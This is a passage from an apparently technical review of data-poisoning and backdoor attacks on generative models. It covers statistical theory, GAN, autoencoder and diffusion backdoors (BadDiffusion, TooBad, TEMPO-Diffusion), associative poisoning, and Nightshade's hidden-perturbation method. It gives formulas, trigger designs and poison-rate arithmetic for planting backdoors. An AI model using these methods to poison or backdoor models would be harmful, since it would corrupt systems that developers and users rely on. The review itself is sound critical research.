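Fendley and colleagues measure an attack's success with a function F(y, y′) between 0 and 1, where y is the correct answer and y′ is the model's output. If the attacker wants a classifier to give any wrong label, F is 1 when y′ differs from y and 0 otherwise. If the attacker wants a particular label, F is 1 only when y′ is that label. The attack success rate is the average of F over test examples that carry the trigger.

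For generated text, F may instead be a score φ(y′) for some quality of the output. Fendley and colleagues use the example of toxicity, with 0 for harmless text and 1 for completely toxic text. The average of such scores is harder to interpret than a count of wrong labels. An average of 0.4 could mean that 40% of the answers are extremely toxic and the rest are harmless, or that every answer is mildly toxic. Counting only answers that score above 0.5 would give 40% in the first case and zero in the second.

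The measure for "any wrong label" doesn't work for generated text. A question can have many good answers, so even an unpoisoned model rarely matches a reference answer word for word. An attacker who wants to make the text worse needs a measure of quality. Fendley and colleagues therefore suggest reporting several measures of ordinary performance, which might include how well a model predicts real text, how closely its summaries overlap with reference summaries, and whether its political bias has shifted.

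An unconditional generator has no test inputs to which an attacker could add a trigger, so the natural measure of success is the share of its samples that match the target. For an ideal generator, this share equals the poison rate. Poisoning 1% of the training data can therefore achieve a success rate of at most 1%, which would be a failure for a backdoor in a classifier.

### How the input separates poison from clean data

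Backdoor theory helps explain why a classifier does not reproduce poison in proportion to its share of the training data. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) studied a classifier with two labels, 0 and 1. In their model, the attacker selects each training example with probability ρ, adds a fixed trigger η to its input and sets its label to 0. The training data is then a mixture of clean examples, with weight 1 − ρ, and triggered examples, with weight ρ.

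A generator would learn this mixture, but a classifier only has to predict the label for a given input. From the definitions of Wang and colleagues, the ideal classifier for the poisoned data gives an input x the label 1 with probability

f(x) = (1 − ρ) c(x) f₀(x) / [(1 − ρ) c(x) + ρ b(x)].

Here c(x) and b(x) are the densities of clean and triggered inputs at x, and f₀(x) is the probability of label 1 in the clean data. For ordinary inputs, b(x) is close to zero and the formula gives f₀(x), so the classifier behaves normally. But if an input that should certainly have label 1 contains a trigger that makes it 10,000 times as common among triggered inputs as among clean ones, 1% poison lowers its probability of label 1 from 100% to about 1%. The same poison would control only 1% of an unconditional generator's samples.

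An actual classifier has to learn this from a limited number of examples. Wang and colleagues proved upper bounds on its error:

error on clean inputs ≤ R/(1 − ρ) + C · [h/(1 − ρ)]^α

error on triggered inputs ≤ R/ρ + C · [h/ρ]^α

R is the classifier's overall error on the poisoned mixture, and C and α are constants that depend on the loss function. The term h measures how much the clean data overlaps with the triggered data. It is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. The bounds require the trigger to be long enough relative to the distance between the two class averages in that direction.

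At a poison rate of 1%, the bound for clean inputs multiplies R by 1.01, and the bound for triggered inputs multiplies it by 100. A rare trigger is easy to hide but harder for the model to learn. The attacker can compensate by choosing a trigger that changes inputs in a direction in which clean data hardly varies, which makes h small.

Wang and colleagues showed that when the clean data in each class is normally distributed, the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the data varies least. The trigger's length must then grow at least in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of training examples. If the data does not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction can succeed. Images of handwritten digits come close to this case because their corners are almost always black, which helps explain why a single bright pixel was enough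 in the experiments by Gu and colleagues.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a simulation with 100 training examples and 20% poison, the backdoor worked best when the trigger pointed in the direction of lowest variance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, increasing the brightness of a square trigger from 15 to 30 out of 255 raised the backdoor's accuracy from 87% to 99%.

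Wang and colleagues extended the result to generative models, but only to those that produce an output Y from an input X. Their theorem covers a trigger added to X in a direction in which clean inputs do not vary. It does not apply to unconditional generators, which have no X.

They tested the extension on a diffusion model that generates handwritten digits from class labels. They added an eleventh class, "10", whose training pictures were sevens with a square in the corner. The model learned to generate marked sevens for the new label and ordinary digits for the others, with a mean squared error below 0.01 in both cases. This is an easy test, since no clean pictures labeled "10" competed with the poison. It shows that a conditional generator can learn a separate output for a separate input, but it does not test how much poison an attacker needs when clean examples share the trigger.

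Real training can violate the theory's assumptions in several ways:

- The density of clean inputs must fall with distance from the class average, at least far from it. A class that contains several distinct kinds of picture may not follow this pattern.
- The victim must learn the poisoned data about as quickly as clean data. A developer who stops training early or filters out unusual examples may prevent the model from learning a rare trigger.
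- The trigger must be the same fixed change to every input. A change in writing style, which some attacks on language models use, does not fit this description.
- The poison rate must stay above some fixed level as the training set grows. An attacker who controls 100 web pages has a shrinking share of a growing data set, and Wang and colleagues leave this case open.

The last gap is the most important for models trained on web data. As ρ approaches zero, the term R/ρ gives no useful guarantee unless R falls faster than ρ.

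### GANs trained on contaminated data

In the 1960s, Peter Huber introduced a model of contaminated data in which a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the distribution of interest, P, and a share ε from an arbitrary distribution G. The statistician tries to recover P without knowing which examples come from G. *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) connected this problem to GANs, using them to estimate the parameters of simple distributions from contaminated data.

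Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2020), in *Robust Density Estimation under Besov IPMs*, studied GANs that learn a much wider range of distributions. They measured error by the largest difference that any discriminator in a given set can find between the averages of its outputs on two distributions. For sufficiently smooth distributions and discriminators, they proved that some GAN has an expected error of at most

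δ + (the best achievable error with n clean examples) + ε,

up to constant and logarithmic factors. The term δ allows for the limited size of the networks. Contamination therefore adds an error proportional to its share, which agrees with the simpler mixture argument. Replacing a share ε of a distribution can change the probability of any event by at most ε.

For the smoothest measures of error, the number of bad examples can grow with the square root of the training set's size before the overall error gets noticeably worse. With a million training pictures, that is about 1,000 bad ones, ignoring constants. A generator could still produce bad pictures 0.1% of the time, which might be enough for some attackers.

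Contamination can add more than ε to the error if the discriminators are sensitive to narrow spikes in the distribution and the bad data forms one, as it would if an attacker added many copies of one picture. When Uppal and colleagues assumed that the contamination had bounded density, which rules out arbitrarily sharp spikes, the added error returned to ε.

Poison can do far more damage to a model too simple to represent the mixture. If a developer fits a single normal distribution by maximum likelihood, its centre is the average of the data. When 99% of the values are around 0 and 1% are at 1,000, the centre moves to about 10. All the model's samples then come from the wrong distribution, rather than 1% of them reproducing the poison. Attackers have the same kind of leverage over simple classifiers.

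The effect of poison depends on how training measures the distance between the model and the data. Maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives no protection against distant outliers. *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (2021) proves that some other distances, which certain GANs approximate, keep the error proportional to ε or to its square root. With these distances, moving the bad data farther away eventually reduces the damage. The proof assumes unlimited data and a discriminator flexible enough to compute the distance exactly.

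Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, applied a related idea to diffusion models. The standard training loss, which corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does not reduce the influence of examples that the model fits badly. They replaced it with losses that do, one of which multiplies each example's usual influence by e^(−m/4), where m is the model's weighted error on that example.

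They then trained small unconditional diffusion models on CIFAR-10 after damaging some pictures with noise, blur or changes in contrast. With the standard loss, the average FID rose from 35.4 on clean data to 48.8 at 10% contamination, 67.7 at 20% and 93.0 at 30%. Their most robust loss reduced the FID at 30% to 77.5. Each average comes from only three runs, which varied by 20 to 30 points at 30% contamination, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The damage was also random, whereas an attacker could choose poison that the model fits easily, which these losses would not suppress.

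The guarantees for GANs rest on conditions that real training does not meet. Uppal and colleagues assume a perfectly optimised GAN, but *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination* (2021) notes that neural network training is not guaranteed to reach the best solution. Uppal and colleagues also assume that the data has a smooth density over the whole space of possible pictures, whereas Wang and colleagues explain invisible triggers by assuming that pictures do not vary at all in some directions. The two theories cannot both describe the same set of photographs exactly, and comparing their formulas would not reveal whether classifiers or generators are easier to poison.

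### Adding data and removing it

Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, found a more general difference between learning to classify and learning a distribution. They call a family of distributions learnable if some procedure can get as close as desired to any member, given enough samples. In the standard theory of classification, if a learner can succeed when its assumptions about the data hold exactly, some learner can do nearly as well as possible when they hold only approximately. They proved that this is not always true for learning distributions.

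The effect of poisoning depends on whether the attacker adds or removes data. If a family of distributions is learnable from clean data, it is still learnable after an attacker adds a share η of bad data, with an extra error of at most a constant times η. The proof uses a procedure that fits a model to every sufficiently large subset of the data, since at least one subset should contain no poison, and then picks the best model. This is infeasible in practice, because even with 100 examples, 10 of them bad, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 90 to keep.

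Removing samples can make learning impossible. To prove this, Ben-David and colleagues start with a family of distributions that no learner could learn from any finite number of samples. They then add to each distribution an item that appears fairly often and identifies it, so the learner only has to wait for that item. An attacker who removes these items leaves the learner with the original, impossible problem.

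The construction is artificial and does not show that deleting a few pictures would ruin an image generator. But Fendley and colleagues describe deletion as understudied, and almost all the attacks on language models they reviewed insert or replace text. The formal result suggests that this gap may matter more for generators than for classifiers.

### A contaminated stream of text

Another branch of theory treats text generation as a game. An adversary secretly chooses a language (an infinite set of valid strings) from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time. After each string, the generator has to produce a new one. It wins if, from some point on, everything it produces is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a generator can win for any such list, even an infinite one. Identifying the language is much harder, and is impossible for many simple lists.

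*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary insert invalid strings into the list and leave out valid ones. It proves that a generator can still win for every such list if the share of invalid strings approaches zero, even if there are infinitely many of them. If the share can stay at any fixed level above zero, there are lists for which no generator can win.

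For example, suppose all strings fall into ten topics, and each of ten languages excludes a different one. The adversary reveals strings from all ten topics equally often. Whichever language is true, exactly 10% of the strings are invalid, but the generator can't tell which, so any topic it chooses might be the excluded one.

Producing a wide variety of valid text is harder still. A generator could win the original game with trivial strings such as "I generated 1" and "I generated 2". When Mehrotra and colleagues required the output to cover a substantial part of the language, an infinite amount of contamination could defeat the generator even if its share of the data approached zero. Coverage was possible again when the adversary could not present difficult strings much too early. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that training on easier text first may help real models cope with bad data.

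These results assume unlimited data and computing time, and the generator only has to succeed eventually. A real language model trains on a finite dataset by gradient descent, and may produce harmful text long before the guarantee applies. The game also has no triggers. If an attacker posts a fixed number of documents, their share of the training set approaches zero as the set grows, so the attack cannot stop a generator from eventually winning the basic game. Wang and colleagues left open whether those documents could still plant a backdoor.

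## Experiments on GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models without text prompts

An unconditional generator's training data contains no latent codes, so researchers who wanted to plant a backdoor could either choose a generator whose training data includes an input or assume the attacker controls training. Most assumed control of training, and many of their attacks also require control of the random noise given to the finished model.

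### Paired road pictures

The earliest of these attacks, described in Ding and colleagues' *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving* (2019), targeted a generator that takes a road picture as input and removes the raindrops. The model learns from pairs of pictures, one with raindrops and one without. In some pairs, Ding and colleagues added a red traffic light to the rainy picture and a green light to the clean one. The trained model removed the raindrops and also turned red lights green. A self-driving car that relied on the cleaned picture might drive through a red light.

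Each poisoned pair links an input to a false output, much as Gu and colleagues linked a sticker to a false label. The trigger here is an ordinary red light, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to the scene once the model is in use. Ding and colleagues report that the attack did not interfere with raindrop removal and was hard to notice during training or use.

Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, object that the attacker needs precise control over both pictures in a pair, which is impractical when the clean and rainy versions are not available together. They therefore group the attack with those that require control of training. Control over the pairs is a demanding requirement, but it only involves access to the data. The attack works even if the victim uses the usual training program and loss function.

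### A second discriminator

In *BAAAN* (2020), Salem, Sautter and colleagues backdoored autoencoders and GANs by changing the training procedure. They used three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity faces).

For the autoencoder, they copied every training picture, added a coloured square to one corner of each copy, and trained on both the originals and the copies. The loss compared the output with the input for unmarked pictures, as usual, but with a target of the attacker's choice for marked ones.

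When the target was one fixed picture, the error on marked inputs was close to zero for all three datasets. Salem and colleagues also tried using the negative of each marked input as the target. On CelebA, the mean squared error for this target was 0.0036, compared with 0.0031 when the same model reconstructed unmarked faces. An autoencoder without the backdoor had an error of about 0.0027, so the backdoor somewhat worsened ordinary performance. The experiment used equal numbers of marked and clean pictures, so it does not show how well the attack works at a low poison rate.

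A GAN has no input image to mark with a trigger, so Salem and colleagues put the trigger in the latent code by changing its last value to −100. The values normally come from a standard normal distribution, which produces a number more than six away from zero about twice in a billion draws, so nobody will activate the backdoor by accident.

They then trained the generator against two discriminators. One of them, D, compared real training pictures with the generator's output for ordinary codes z. The other, D_b, compared pictures from the attacker's target distribution with the output for triggered codes z_b. The generator learned to

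maximise ½ · (average of log D(G(z))) + ½ · (average of log D_b(G(z_b))).

The generator therefore received separate feedback on ordinary and triggered codes, which a normal GAN's single discriminator cannot provide.

For ordinary codes, the backdoored GANs had FID scores of 4.4 on MNIST, 8.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CelebA, all within about 2% of the scores of clean GANs. For triggered codes, the scores were comparable to but somewhat worse than those of clean GANs restricted to the target pictures.

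The targets were fairly easy, though, because Salem and colleagues chose subsets of the pictures the GAN was already learning to produce: the digits 0 to 4, three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and female faces. An attacker could use such a backdoor to skew a supposedly balanced set of generated faces, but the experiment did not test whether the GAN could produce pictures completely unlike its training data.

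### Rewriting a finished generator

Rawat and colleagues tried to make generators of handwritten digits and small photographs produce an image unlike their usual output, a cartoon devil's face, for one particular latent code. Adding the face to the training data had worked poorly, so they assumed an attacker who changes the generator directly and passes it on, for example through a website that offers free models.

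Their attacks minimise a loss with two parts,

L_stealth + λ · ‖G\*(z_trigger) − x_target‖²,

where G\* is the backdoored generator, z_trigger is the attacker's code and x_target is the devil's face. The second part measures how far the triggered output is from the target. L_stealth measures how far the generator is from behaving normally on other codes, and λ sets the balance between the two.

In the TrAIL attack, the attacker trains a generator from scratch and uses the ordinary training loss as L_stealth. ReD starts with a trained generator and penalises any change in its output for randomly drawn codes. ReX uses the same penalty but keeps the original parameters fixed, adds neurons and trains only those. ReD and ReX require no training pictures, since the attacker can compare the new generator with the old one, so the poison rate doesn't apply to them.

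The table shows results for a common type of GAN, including results for a version of the attack by Salem and colleagues. The distance is the squared difference between the triggered output and the devil's face.

| Attack | Distance, MNIST | FID, MNIST | Distance, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 7.7 | – | 51.4 |
| Two discriminators (Salem and colleagues) | 0.14 | 9.7 | 1.02 | 54.3 |
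| TrAIL | 0.16 | 7.9 | 2.26 | 53.6 |
| ReD | 0.008 | 7.0 | 0.003 | 51.5 |
| ReX | 0.41 | 7.0 | 0.003 | 51.6 |

All these distances are tiny. Among a million pictures from the MNIST generator without a backdoor, the closest to the devil's face was at a distance of about 1,820. ReD and ReX barely changed the quality of ordinary pictures. The same methods worked on a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, and could make one set of codes produce a whole distribution of clothing pictures while other codes still produced digits.

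Rawat and colleagues then attacked StyleGAN, a large generator of realistic faces that takes more than 41 days to train on one graphics processor. In under a day on a similar processor, they planted a backdoor that made it produce a picture of a stop sign. The attack added about 18% to the number of parameters and changed the pixels of ordinary faces by an average of just over 2%. They also made a generator of one-second piano excerpts produce a drum sound. An attacker who can distribute the altered model can therefore plant a backdoor in far less computing time than the model took to train.

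Getting a victim to activate the backdoor is harder, because the attacker has to supply or predict the latent input that triggers it. Rawat and colleagues suggest that an insider might do this, or that an attacker could publish the model with sample code that puts the random number generator in a known state. Otherwise, the harm is mostly to the victim's reputation.

### Triggers in the starting noise

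Two attacks from 2023 extended this approach to diffusion models. In ordinary training, if x₀ is a clean picture and ε is random noise, the noisy version of the picture at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The number ᾱ_t falls from 1 for a clean picture to almost 0 at the last step, where only noise remains.

Chou, Chen and Ho designed BadDiffusion, which uses a different formula for poisoned examples. As *TEMPO-Diffusion* sets it out, the formula is

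x_t = √ᾱ_t · y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where y is the attacker's target picture and r is the trigger, also a picture. Suppose √ᾱ_t is 0.6 at some step. An ordinary example then consists of 0.6 times the training picture plus 0.8 times the noise. A poisoned one consists of 0.6 times the target, 0.4 times the trigger and 0.8 times the noise. At the last step the target has almost vanished, and what remains is noise with the trigger added to it.

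The loss changes too. The network has to predict ε for an ordinary example, but ε plus a multiple of r for a poisoned one, so it learns to remove the trigger along with the noise and move towards the target. The finished model produces the target when it starts from noise plus the trigger, and an ordinary picture when it starts from ordinary noise.

In *TrojDiff* (2023), Chen, Song and Li similarly changed the noising process so that their target pictures end up as a "biased Gaussian distribution", meaning random noise whose average is shifted away from zero. They motivate the work by pointing out that developers collect training data from many sources and can't easily check it. But their attack also requires changing the training program, because a standard one adds noise with an average of zero whatever pictures it receives. Someone who only contributed pictures therefore couldn't carry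 it out. The same is true of BadDiffusion, even though researchers report a poison rate for such attacks.

Both attacks also assume that the attacker controls sampling, an assumption that *TEMPO-Diffusion* criticises. Ordinary starting noise has a negligible chance of containing a conspicuous trigger, so a success rate near 100% with the trigger present has little practical value if the attacker cannot alter the noise on the victim's machine. Attackers who run the model on their own machines can control the noise, but they gain little by making the model generate a picture they already have. The threat is more realistic when an insider or a supplier of sampling software can alter the noise in someone else's system.

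### Success at very low poison rates

Later research made these attacks more efficient but still relied on that assumption. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, greatly reduced the poison rate by choosing the trigger more carefully. Earlier researchers had often picked one by hand, such as a small stop sign. Truong and Le noticed that some triggers worked much better than others under the same training, and looked for a good one before changing the model.

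Their search starts with a clean diffusion model and keeps its parameters fixed. It adjusts the trigger δ to minimise the average over random steps t and random noise ε of

‖a(t) · y + b(t) · ε − M(ε + δ, t)‖².

Here M(ε + δ, t) is the partly denoised picture that the clean model produces at step t when it starts from noise with the trigger. The other two terms give the target picture y with the amount of noise appropriate to step t. The search finds a trigger that already pushes the clean model towards the target, so the later training has less to change. Truong and Le also let the trigger change only a fifth of the noise values, each by at most 0.15 (the noise itself has a standard deviation of 1), which makes the trigger hard to see.

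They then fine-tuned the model using the method of VillanDiffusion, a 2023 attack that generalises BadDiffusion. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with a picture of a hat as the target. UIBDiffusion, a 2025 attack, also uses an inconspicuous trigger.

| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | Truong and Le |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
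| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

A rate of 0.2% is 100 of the 50,000 training pictures. The results were similar when the target was a cat (66% at the lowest poison rate) or a stop sign (63%). At 5% poison, the attack almost always succeeded after three to five passes through the data, while the earlier methods needed 30 to 50 passes at twice the poison rate for comparable results. The search for the trigger took about five minutes.

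Such low poisoning rates don't work on every diffusion model. On noise conditional score networks, a related design, the attack needed a poisoning rate of 25% to succeed 69% of the time, and the two earlier attacks failed at poisoning rates below 50%. On larger images of faces, Truong and Le tested only poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, and the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time at both.

Truong and Le argue that low poison rates make the attack practical because attackers can usually poison only a small part of the training data. That limit would matter if the victim trained the model, but in their scenario the attacker fine-tunes and publishes it, and so can use any poison rate. For this attacker, the benefits of a low rate are speed and less damage to ordinary pictures, which might help the model escape suspicion. The 0.2% figure does not show that someone could backdoor a diffusion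 model by slipping 100 pictures into a data set of 50,000. The attack also still requires the trigger to be in the starting noise.

### A backdoor that needs no trigger during use

The attack in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, also from 2026, does not require controlling the noise. The attacker trains a diffusion model that takes a class label as input, then offers the model for download. A victim uses it to make extra training pictures for a classifier. Some of the pictures generated for one particular class contain a feature the attacker planted.

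An earlier attack, DevilDiffusion, also tried to do without a trigger at this stage. It relied on rare random draws of noise that resemble the trigger. The newer attack limits the change to part of the denoising process and to one class. During training, the researchers added a small pattern to the noise for a chosen range of steps. They trained the model to respond to this noise with pictures containing a magenta square of 8 by 8 pixels for the victim class, and with normal pictures for the other classes. The model therefore learned to ignore the pattern unless the label was the victim class.

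The researchers tested the model on in-painting, where it fills in a missing part of a picture. They used three datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German road signs) and CALISA (a new set of Canadian and US road signs). In one version of the attack, the model produced a different class with the square added when asked for the victim class. In another, it produced the correct class with the square, so the label still looked right. In a third, it could produce any class with the square.

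The table shows how often the square appeared in pictures of the victim class when the model used its standard sampling method.

| Data set | Version | Ordinary noise | Noise with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Different class | 28.5% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Correct class | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any class | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| GTSRB | Different class | 22.3% | 23.6% |
| GTSRB | Correct class | 11.5% | 14.1% |
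| GTSRB | Any class | 6.2% | 36.5% |
| CALISA | Different class | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| CALISA | Correct class | 11.7% | 17.4% |
| CALISA | Any class | 18.4% | 23.0% |

Under ordinary noise, the square appeared in at most 0.3% of pictures of other classes. FID was at most 0.2 higher than a clean model's, and in most cases it was lower. With a faster sampling method, the rates under ordinary noise were similar, at 3.9% to 21.9%, but the trigger raised them to between 29.7% and 98.4%. With that method, FID also rose by up to 3.2 on CIFAR-10, a change the researchers call negligible.

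A smaller pattern can make accidental activation more likely, presumably because random noise resembles it more often. In one experiment on GTSRB, the rate of activation under ordinary noise was about 15% for a 4 by 4 pixel pattern, compared with 1% for an 8 by 8 pattern. Patterns added in the last half of denoising mostly failed, which suggests that the content of the picture is largely fixed by then.

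With the standard method, adding the trigger made little difference in most of the nine settings. The class label seems to cause most of the effect, so the attacker may not need the altered noise. By the mixture argument, if an outsider put magenta squares on 20% of the training pictures for one class, an ideal generator would put them on 20% of the pictures it made for that class. Comparing the attack with this simpler one, at the same rate, would show how much the attacker gains from controlling training. One advantage might be that the attacker can hide the poison, because the victim receives the model without the training pictures.

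### Changing which features appear together

Mohus and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only the data. They describe one earlier attack of this kind, published by Chaudhury and colleagues in 2021, which altered pixels so that a model learned unimportant details and produced worse pictures overall. Their own, more selective attack, associative poisoning, changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs overall.

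Suppose a training set contains 1,000 portraits. Half of the people wear glasses, half are smiling, and the two features are independent, so there are 250 portraits of each combination. The attacker replaces 50 portraits of people who wear glasses but aren't smiling with 50 of people who wear glasses and smile. They also replace 50 portraits of people who smile without glasses with 50 of people who do neither.

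| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Smile only | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Glasses only | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.30 |

There are still 500 people with glasses and 500 who smile, so counting either feature reveals nothing. But 60% of those with glasses are now smiling, compared with 40% of the others. Mohus and colleagues measure the link with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always appear together. Writing P₁₁ for the share with both features, P₀₀ for the share with neither and P₁₀ and P₀₁ for the shares with only one, the coefficient is

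(P₀₀ · P₁₁ − P₁₀ · P₀₁) / √(P(glasses) · P(no glasses) · P(smile) · P(no smile)).

In the example this is (0.30 · 0.30 − 0.20 · 0.20) / √(0.5⁴) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

Shifting each share by 0.05 required replacing 100 of the 1,000 portraits, or 10%. The correlation is proportional to the fraction replaced, so replacing 1% would give a correlation of only 0.02. An attacker who could add portraits but not remove any would have to add 250 to reach 0.2, half showing people with both features and half showing people with neither. These would make up 20% of the enlarged set. The attack is subtle, but its effect is no larger than the mixture argument allows.

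Poisoning can also remove a correlation between two features. In CelebA, high cheekbones are less common among men, with a correlation of about −0.25. Based on the shares that Mohus and colleagues report, replacing about 12% of the pictures would make the two features independent.

### How well generators learned the false link

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on Diffusion-StyleGAN, a GAN that adds noise to stabilise training, and on DDPM-IP, an unconditional diffusion model. They used CelebA and Recipe1M, a collection of food photographs, with all pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The attacker knew the data set but not the model or its settings. Replacement pictures came from a held-out part of the same collection, so each was a genuine photograph. For each experimental configuration, they trained ten clean and ten poisoned models with different random seeds, and each model took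 four to eight days to train. They then used existing classifiers to identify the features in the generated pictures.

The table gives the average correlation in those pictures. The diffusion model could not learn Recipe1M reliably, so only the GAN has results for that dataset.

| Features | Model | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and lipstick | GAN | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| High cheekbones and male | GAN | −0.14 | 0.44 |
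| Open mouth and lipstick | Diffusion | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| High cheekbones and male | Diffusion | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Olive oil and eggs | GAN | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Vanilla extract and baking soda | GAN | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The correlation increased in all six settings, and each increase was statistically significant. The increases ranged from 0.03 for olive oil and eggs to almost 0.6 for cheekbones and sex in the GAN.

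These figures come from very heavy poisoning. The largest CelebA attack replaced 70,170 of 121,599 training pictures, or 58%, and left no pictures of men without high cheekbones. By the formula above, the correlation in the training data rose from about −0.25 to more than 0.9. The GAN reproduced less than half of that correlation, and the diffusion model less than a fifth. Mohus and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to imperfect learning and to errors by the classifiers that identified the features.

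The attack also needed about 35,000 replacement pictures of men with high cheekbones. A held-out fifth of CelebA should contain only about 5,300 such pictures, so the researchers presumably used many of them several times. A model trained on so many repeats might behave differently from one trained on distinct pictures of the same kind.

They also tested the GAN and the lipstick features with the attacker controlling smaller shares of the data, from 5% to 30% in steps of 5%, and again trained ten models at each level. The correlation was significantly higher than in clean models at 10% and above, but not at 5%. This fits the arithmetic in the portrait example, where a small share produces a small correlation that is hard to distinguish from the differences between training runs.

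The evidence that the attack is hard to detect is mixed. No feature's frequency changed significantly in the six main settings, but the test could have missed a fairly large change. Among the 20 GANs in the cheekbone experiment, clean and poisoned together, the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%, compared with 45% in the training data. Because the share varied so much between random seeds, ten models per group are too few to show that the attack didn't change it.

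Mohus and colleagues describe the FID scores of clean and poisoned models as nearly identical, but they found statistically significant differences in some experiments. For the GAN on CelebA, FID was significantly higher after both attacks. It was significantly lower in the experiment on vanilla and baking soda, and did not differ significantly for the diffusion model or for olive oil and eggs. They argue that a real victim would have no clean model for comparison, so a modest difference would not arouse suspicion. This is plausible, especially since the victim would normally compute FID against the poisoned training set.

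Attempts to link average colours, such as the amounts of red and green in a picture, were less successful. Only one of six such attacks on the GAN had a significant effect. In the diffusion model, an attack meant to strengthen the link between green and blue weakened it slightly. The evidence for associative poisoning is therefore strongest for features that are either present or absent.

### Access to data and control of training

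The attacks differ in what the attacker has to control, both while the model trains and when someone uses it.

| Attack | Control during training | Condition for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Data, including both pictures in a pair | A red light in the input picture |
| Salem and colleagues, autoencoder | Data and loss function | A coloured square on the input picture |
| Salem and colleagues, GAN | Data and training procedure | A chosen latent code |
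| Rawat and colleagues | Loss function or finished model | A chosen latent code |
| BadDiffusion and *TrojDiff* | Noising process and loss function | A trigger in the starting noise |
| Truong and Le | Noising process and loss function | A trigger in the starting noise |
| *TEMPO-Diffusion* | Noising process and loss function | A request for the victim class |
| Mohus and colleagues | Data | None |

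Only the attacks by Ding and colleagues and by Mohus and colleagues work through the data alone. Ding and colleagues attack a generator whose training pairs include an input, while Mohus and colleagues change proportions without trying to produce a particular picture on demand. The remaining attacks are model poisoning, which is a reason to be careful about downloading a generator from a stranger but is weak evidence about the danger of training one on pictures from the web.

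There is little direct evidence on that danger for generators without any input. Rawat and colleagues needed at least 10% poison to make a GAN reproduce a foreign picture reasonably well, and Mohus and colleagues found no significant effect below 10% in the one setting where they tried smaller shares. Neither result rules out a successful attack with less poison, particularly if the attacker accepts that the target will appear only rarely. But the success rates of over 90% at 1% poison come from experiments in which the attacker also rewrites the training procedure.

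## Experiments on text-to-image models

An attacker who can only add training data can influence a text-to-image model more than an unconditional generator, because a poisoned image competes mainly with clean images whose captions mention the same thing.

Suppose a word occurs in 10,000 of 100 million captions, and an attacker adds 1,000 pictures captioned with that word. The poison makes up 0.001% of the data but about 9% of the examples with the word (1,000 of 11,000). An unconditional generator that reproduced its training distribution exactly would produce the attacker's content once in 100,000 samples, while an equally accurate text-to-image model would produce it for one in eleven prompts containing the word. The attacker would need just over 10,000 pictures to outnumber the clean examples, which is still only 0.01% of the data.

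The rarity of the word matters more than the size of the data set. A set of 1,000 poisoned pictures would make up 91% of the examples for a word that appears in only 100 clean captions, but 0.1% for a word that appears in a million.

### How Nightshade works

Earlier attacks had typically needed poison approaching 20% of the training set, which seemed to make them impractical against models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) based an attack on how rarely most concepts appear in the training data. They examined the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of about 600 million pictures from the web, and found that more than 92% of concepts, counting both objects and styles, each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, or 240,000 pictures.

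Their attacker can add a small number of captioned pictures to the training data but has no access to the training program or the finished model. The attacker also has a copy of an open-source text-to-image model, which may differ from the one the victim trains.

The simplest attack under these conditions is to caption pictures of cats as dogs. A person or an automatic filter could easily notice the mismatch, so Nightshade hides it. The attacker starts with a real picture x of a dog and a caption that fits it, then generates an "anchor" picture x_a of a cat. A program searches for a change δ to the dog picture that will

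minimise D(F(x + δ), F(x_a)), subject to a limit on how visible δ is.

F is the part of the open-source model that converts a picture into numerical features, and D is the distance between two sets of features. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, but its features resemble those of a cat picture. Because the caption still looks correct, this is a clean-label attack.

This works because Stable Diffusion does not train on pixels directly. An encoder first compresses each picture into a short code, the diffusion model learns to generate such codes, and a decoder turns them back into pictures. If the code for a dog picture resembles the code for a cat picture, the model learns to generate something like a cat. One would not expect this from the mixture argument alone, since an ideal generator that reproduced its training pictures exactly would respond to "dog" with slightly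 altered pictures of dogs.

Nightshade's poison is also more uniform than ordinary data. The attacker chooses captions that focus on the target concept and anchor images that all show the same replacement concept. Clean pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, so they change the model less consistently than the poisoned images do.

### How many pictures it needed

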